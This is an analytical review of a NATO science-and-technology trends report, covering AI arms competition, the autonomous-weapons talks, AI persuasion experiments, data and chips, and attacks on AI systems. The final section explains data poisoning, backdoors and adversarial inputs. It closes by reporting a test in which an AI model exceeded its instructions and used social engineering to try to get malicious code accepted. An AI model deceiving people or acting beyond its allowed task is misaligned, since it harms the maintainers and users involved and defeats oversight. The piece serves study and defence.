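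The AI appendix reports a dispute over whether competition in AI between the United States and China amounts to a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and all end up less secure although none wanted a conflict. One side compares the spread of AI to that of nuclear weapons and fears that it could raise security concerns and shift global power as the two countries compete. The other side denies that the competition, however fierce, is a security dilemma, and worries more about particular technological and political risks, such as the spread of Chinese technical standards through the world market.

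Reding and colleagues give each view only a few sentences and do not choose between them, though they warn elsewhere that over-reliance on AI will lead to an arms race. Which view is right depends largely on whether states can tell defensive AI from offensive AI. This is difficult because inspectors can't count a rival's algorithms as they can missile silos, and the same software may guide an interceptor or an attack drone. For weapons, that supports the pessimists. Contests over technical standards are different, because a country can lose one without anyone fearing an attack.

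The paper proposes that governments and military bodies cooperate in regulating AI, or at least agree on a shared ethical vision and criteria for responsible use.

### NATO's principles and the UN talks

NATO already had such criteria for its own members. Its first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reding and colleagues mention the strategy and its principles but don't examine whether the principles could be applied in the fast engagements described in the next appendix.

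NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI. The revised strategy also calls for alliance-wide testing, evaluation, verification and validation, including a network of test centres. This is close to what the STO had requested, although sharing test centres does not by itself create a common standard.

Meanwhile, in 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System, which uses AI to combine and analyse battlefield data, from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The system grew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that the 2023 report had cited as an example of joining AI with drones. NATO's Science & Technology Organization (STO) also has a research prototype, ANTICIPE, for exploring how AI could improve command decisions, according to its *2024 NATO STO Highlights*. Both tools advise people and do not fire weapons, and they are the kind of decision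 support that Reding and colleagues wanted NATO to accredit by a common procedure before use.

Progress outside NATO has been slower. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the parties scheduled two one-week sessions of government experts for 2026, followed by a review conference from 16 to 20 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement.

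Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening such negotiations. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

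The conference ran a day over and ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The American position matters particularly for NATO. Reding and colleagues had hoped for at least a shared ethical vision, but in Geneva the United States, the alliance's most powerful member, opposed firmer rules that Belgium, another member, had proposed negotiating.

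## Disinformation, data and attacks on AI: the warnings and later experiments

Reding and colleagues also expected opponents to use AI against NATO without firing a weapon. In their appendices on AI and data, they warned of attacks on public opinion, the information commanders rely on, and the alliance's AI systems. Attacks on public opinion are a form of cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how an opponent's population, soldiers or leaders perceive, think and decide.

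### How an AI influence campaign would work

Reding and colleagues describe the parts of a disinformation campaign separately, but the parts fit together in a sequence. First, a program sorts large numbers of social media posts by topic and mood. Suppose it finds that people in a port town are angry about the noise from a NATO exercise. The campaigners build a story on that anger, for example that the exercise has poisoned the town's water. They then use generative AI to produce fake posts, a recording of a worried doctor and a video of dead fish. Bots, which are accounts run by programs, spread this material and reply to people who comment. Because opponents will be able to target particular individuals and social groups, the campaign can also send parents a version about sick children and fishermen a version about lost income.

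The same techniques could deceive soldiers. Reding and colleagues warn that AI will probably allow "realistic simulation of friendly and enemy personnel" over communications links and in broadcasts. A platoon might hear a fake of its commander's voice on the radio, ordering a retreat. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them (Simon, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). The fake order is manipulation and doesn't need to change anyone's opinions, so experiments on political persuasion can't show how well it would work, and the best defence is a reliable way to check who is speaking.

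NATO could use these methods too. One of the report's conjecture cards imagines imitating an adversary's communications in real time "to destroy trust".

The report also claims that conflict between AI systems had already begun, mainly in disinformation. In such a conflict, one side's programs produce and spread false material while the other side's try to detect and block it. The claim is plausible, but the report supports it with a single reference and describes no incident.

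Reding and colleagues also drew the other warnings from their reading, much of it in the National Security Commission's report. They quote its prediction that adversaries will act "with micro-precision but at a macro-scale". They themselves expected AI to "greatly increase the scale and effectiveness" of attacks that combine fake media with bots. They had good reason to expect greater scale, since software can write a thousand posts as easily as ten. But they gave no figures for how many people such a campaign had persuaded, and researchers have since produced much better evidence on that question.

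### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person arguing for that position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

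| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the debaters many advantages. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

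The AI's lead came largely from speed and volume. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

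This result reduces the threat from bots that pose as people. An account that answers every comment instantly with 300 words is recognizable as a bot, but one that writes like a person loses most of its advantage over a skilled human. Such bots would still be much cheaper than people, and one operator could run thousands of them.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. A campaign trying to influence an election would therefore do best to reach people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly.

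In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade people to believe false claims, as disinformation campaigns try to do. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards help when a campaign depends on a commercial chatbot, but a government that runs its own model can leave them out.

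In all these studies, people had a conversation in which the AI set out to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to ordinary life. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

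Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. This is a strong objection to treating the laboratory results as a forecast. But the covert chatbot may have failed mainly because people seldom raised the subject, and a social media campaign doesn't have to wait for them to raise it. In the experiment, the manipulator also controls a chatbot that people use for weeks, which a hostile government could do only by supplying the chatbot or secretly altering someone else's.

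Advertising already gives campaigns a cheap way to reach people who didn't ask for a debate. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the strongest and xAI's Grok the weakest. But an advertisement needs only a few seconds of attention, while the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which they note would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

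The evidence on targeting is mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring AI messages to the individual was little more persuasive than using one generic message. They also found little gain from letting people interact with the AI, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reported that conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed message. The warning about "micro-precision" therefore has less support than the warning about volume. Targeting could still help a campaign decide whom to approach, even if tailoring the words adds little.

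### Influence outside the laboratory

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on a real forum without permission. Over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view, and the bots received 137, about one for every 13 comments. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, personalised comments did best, which conflicts with the result on tailored messages. The experiment shows that bots can pass unnoticed and win arguments in public. But its subjects, unlike people scrolling through the news, had asked to hear opposing arguments.

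There is much more evidence about what operators do in actual campaigns than about what they achieve. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce material quickly in many languages. The institute cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

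Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. If every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. The argument is somewhat convincing for political campaigns, since consultants would be eager to advertise a success. It is weaker for covert state campaigns, because their operators hide their work and outsiders can seldom separate its effects from those of everything else in the news.

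So far, the prediction of greater scale has been more accurate than the prediction of greater effectiveness. Reding and colleagues also expected social media to merge with "increasingly sophisticated chatbots" over at least the next decade. That was a good forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that users bring chatbots into public political arguments.

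In 2023 the STO was already working on defences, including an early-warning system for cognitive warfare and a study of how to counter misinformation aimed at a country's population. It also held a workshop on disinformation that year. The 2025 successor report lists "fragmenting public trust" as one of its six main trends (NATO, 2025). An early-warning system would need to do more than count hostile posts, because the experiments suggest that many such posts persuade few people.

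### Too much data, and too little of the right kind

Reding and colleagues regard data as the technology on which all the others depend. They write that the world created 94 zettabytes of data in 2022 and that the annual amount should double every two years. (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and a laptop's drive holds roughly one terabyte.) At that rate, the total would pass 100,000 zettabytes a year by 2043. The calculation is right, since 21 years of such growth gives about 136,000.

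The other figures don't fit the same trend. Doubling every two years gives about 266 zettabytes for 2025, but the report's estimate of 463 exabytes a day for that year adds up to only 169 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Growth from 94 to 169 zettabytes in three years means doubling about every three and a half years, which would give about 5,700 zettabytes in 2043, not 100,000. The report also puts data created in 2021 and 2022 at 90% of all data ever created. If output doubles every two years, the latest two years account for only half of the total, and reaching 90% would require tenfold growth every two years.

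Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 evidently takes these numbers from different sources without comparing them. The mistakes do little harm to its argument, because the alliance's problem is not a shortage of data. By the report's figures, 80–90% of new data is unstructured and people use only 0.5% of digital data.

AI needs data that somebody has selected, checked and labelled. A company can find millions of labelled cat pictures online, but an army that wants to recognise a new enemy launcher may have only a dozen images, taken from a distance and in bad light. The appendix on electronics proposes remedying this shortage in radar and electronic warfare by collecting data on a large scale, labelling it with verified facts and sharing it with research institutions. This is among the report's most practical recommendations, but allies would first have to agree on who owns the data and who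 may see it.

Reding and colleagues expected companies to lead the development of data technology for the next 20 years. NATO can benefit from their investment but would have limited control over how the products change. Suppliers might also refuse to explain how a program reached its recommendation, to protect their intellectual property. Opponents can buy many of the same data, tools and encryption methods.

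When commanders depend on data, their trust in it becomes a new target for attackers. Reding and colleagues expected cyber and information attacks to become more covert and to aim at undermining NATO's decisions. Suppose an intruder moves a few enemy units on a digital map. The commander may miss the change and send troops to the wrong place, or notice it, stop trusting the whole map, and lose hours while staff check everything by radio, including the parts that are correct. The attacker gains either way, and needs only one convincing error to cause the second result. Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 also points out that more data and better algorithms don't guarantee better decisions.

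### Computing power and chips

The report begins its discussion of computing with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Reding and colleagues expected silicon chips to reach hard physical limits within about ten years and reviewed several ways around them. New materials such as gallium nitride could reduce heat and power use. Designers could stack circuits in three dimensions or build neuromorphic chips, whose structure imitates the brain. AI could help lay out the circuits, which might make advanced chip design available to many more countries and companies. China and others were investing in new materials partly in the hope of bypassing the restrictions they faced on existing technology.

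Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 described quantum computing as the only approach under study that promised exponential improvements in performance. It predicted "substantial (although not revolutionary)" gains from ordinary semiconductors. It also described heated competition over supercomputers, in which the United States had recently announced the world's fastest machine but China was generally thought to have the most. The surveyed experts rated advanced computing and software at technology readiness level (TRL) 7–8, close to a finished product, and expected it to mature by 2030.

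Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 treats computing mainly as a way to analyse large amounts of data and to put more intelligence into small devices such as sensors and drones. It expected AI to advance partly by needing less data, but developers instead made their leading models far more capable by training them on enormous amounts of text, in data centres full of specialised chips. The appendices don't estimate how many chips or how much electricity such training would take, or discuss which allies could afford it. Those omissions matter because a country can have excellent AI researchers and still be unable to train a leading model.

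*Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043* identified chips as a strategic asset and noted that growing demand for data would raise demand for energy, but it didn't connect these points to AI training.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and deceptive inputs

An attacker can interfere with an AI system at any stage of its life. Reding and colleagues distinguish several methods.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns. If enough pictures of missile launchers are labelled "truck", the finished program may overlook launchers. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model. The model works normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a mark painted on a vehicle, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The report warns in particular about free, pre-trained models with backdoors. Ordinary testing can easily miss them because the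 testers don't know the trigger, which is a serious problem for the accreditation procedures that the STO wants.

Deceptive inputs attack a system that is already in use. Image changes too small for a person to see can make a program misidentify what the image shows, as can camouflage designed to fool software. The report adds that an opponent could use AI to simulate the radar signature of a NATO vehicle without measuring the real one.

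According to Reding and colleagues, such attacks depend on good intelligence about the target system. That should make them harder, but the protection is weaker in the market they describe. If NATO and its opponents buy similar commercial software, an opponent can practise on its own copy.

Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043 calls counter-AI a difficult technical challenge "yet to be solved" and says that detecting manipulation isn't straightforward either. The experts' low readiness rating for the field is consistent with that view. The report sensibly proposes extending AI testing tools to monitor systems in operation and securing the whole software and data supply chain. It also lists directed energy, signature reduction and novel materials as countermeasures. These may help to destroy an attacking drone or hide a vehicle from one, but they can't remove false labels from a dataset.

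Software supply chains also depend on people, so an AI that can persuade people could also get malicious code into software. In the summer of 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute, an AI model went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering, or psychological manipulation, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Reding and colleagues had warned about hostile states planting backdoors in open-source models, but here nobody had told the AI to deceive anyone.
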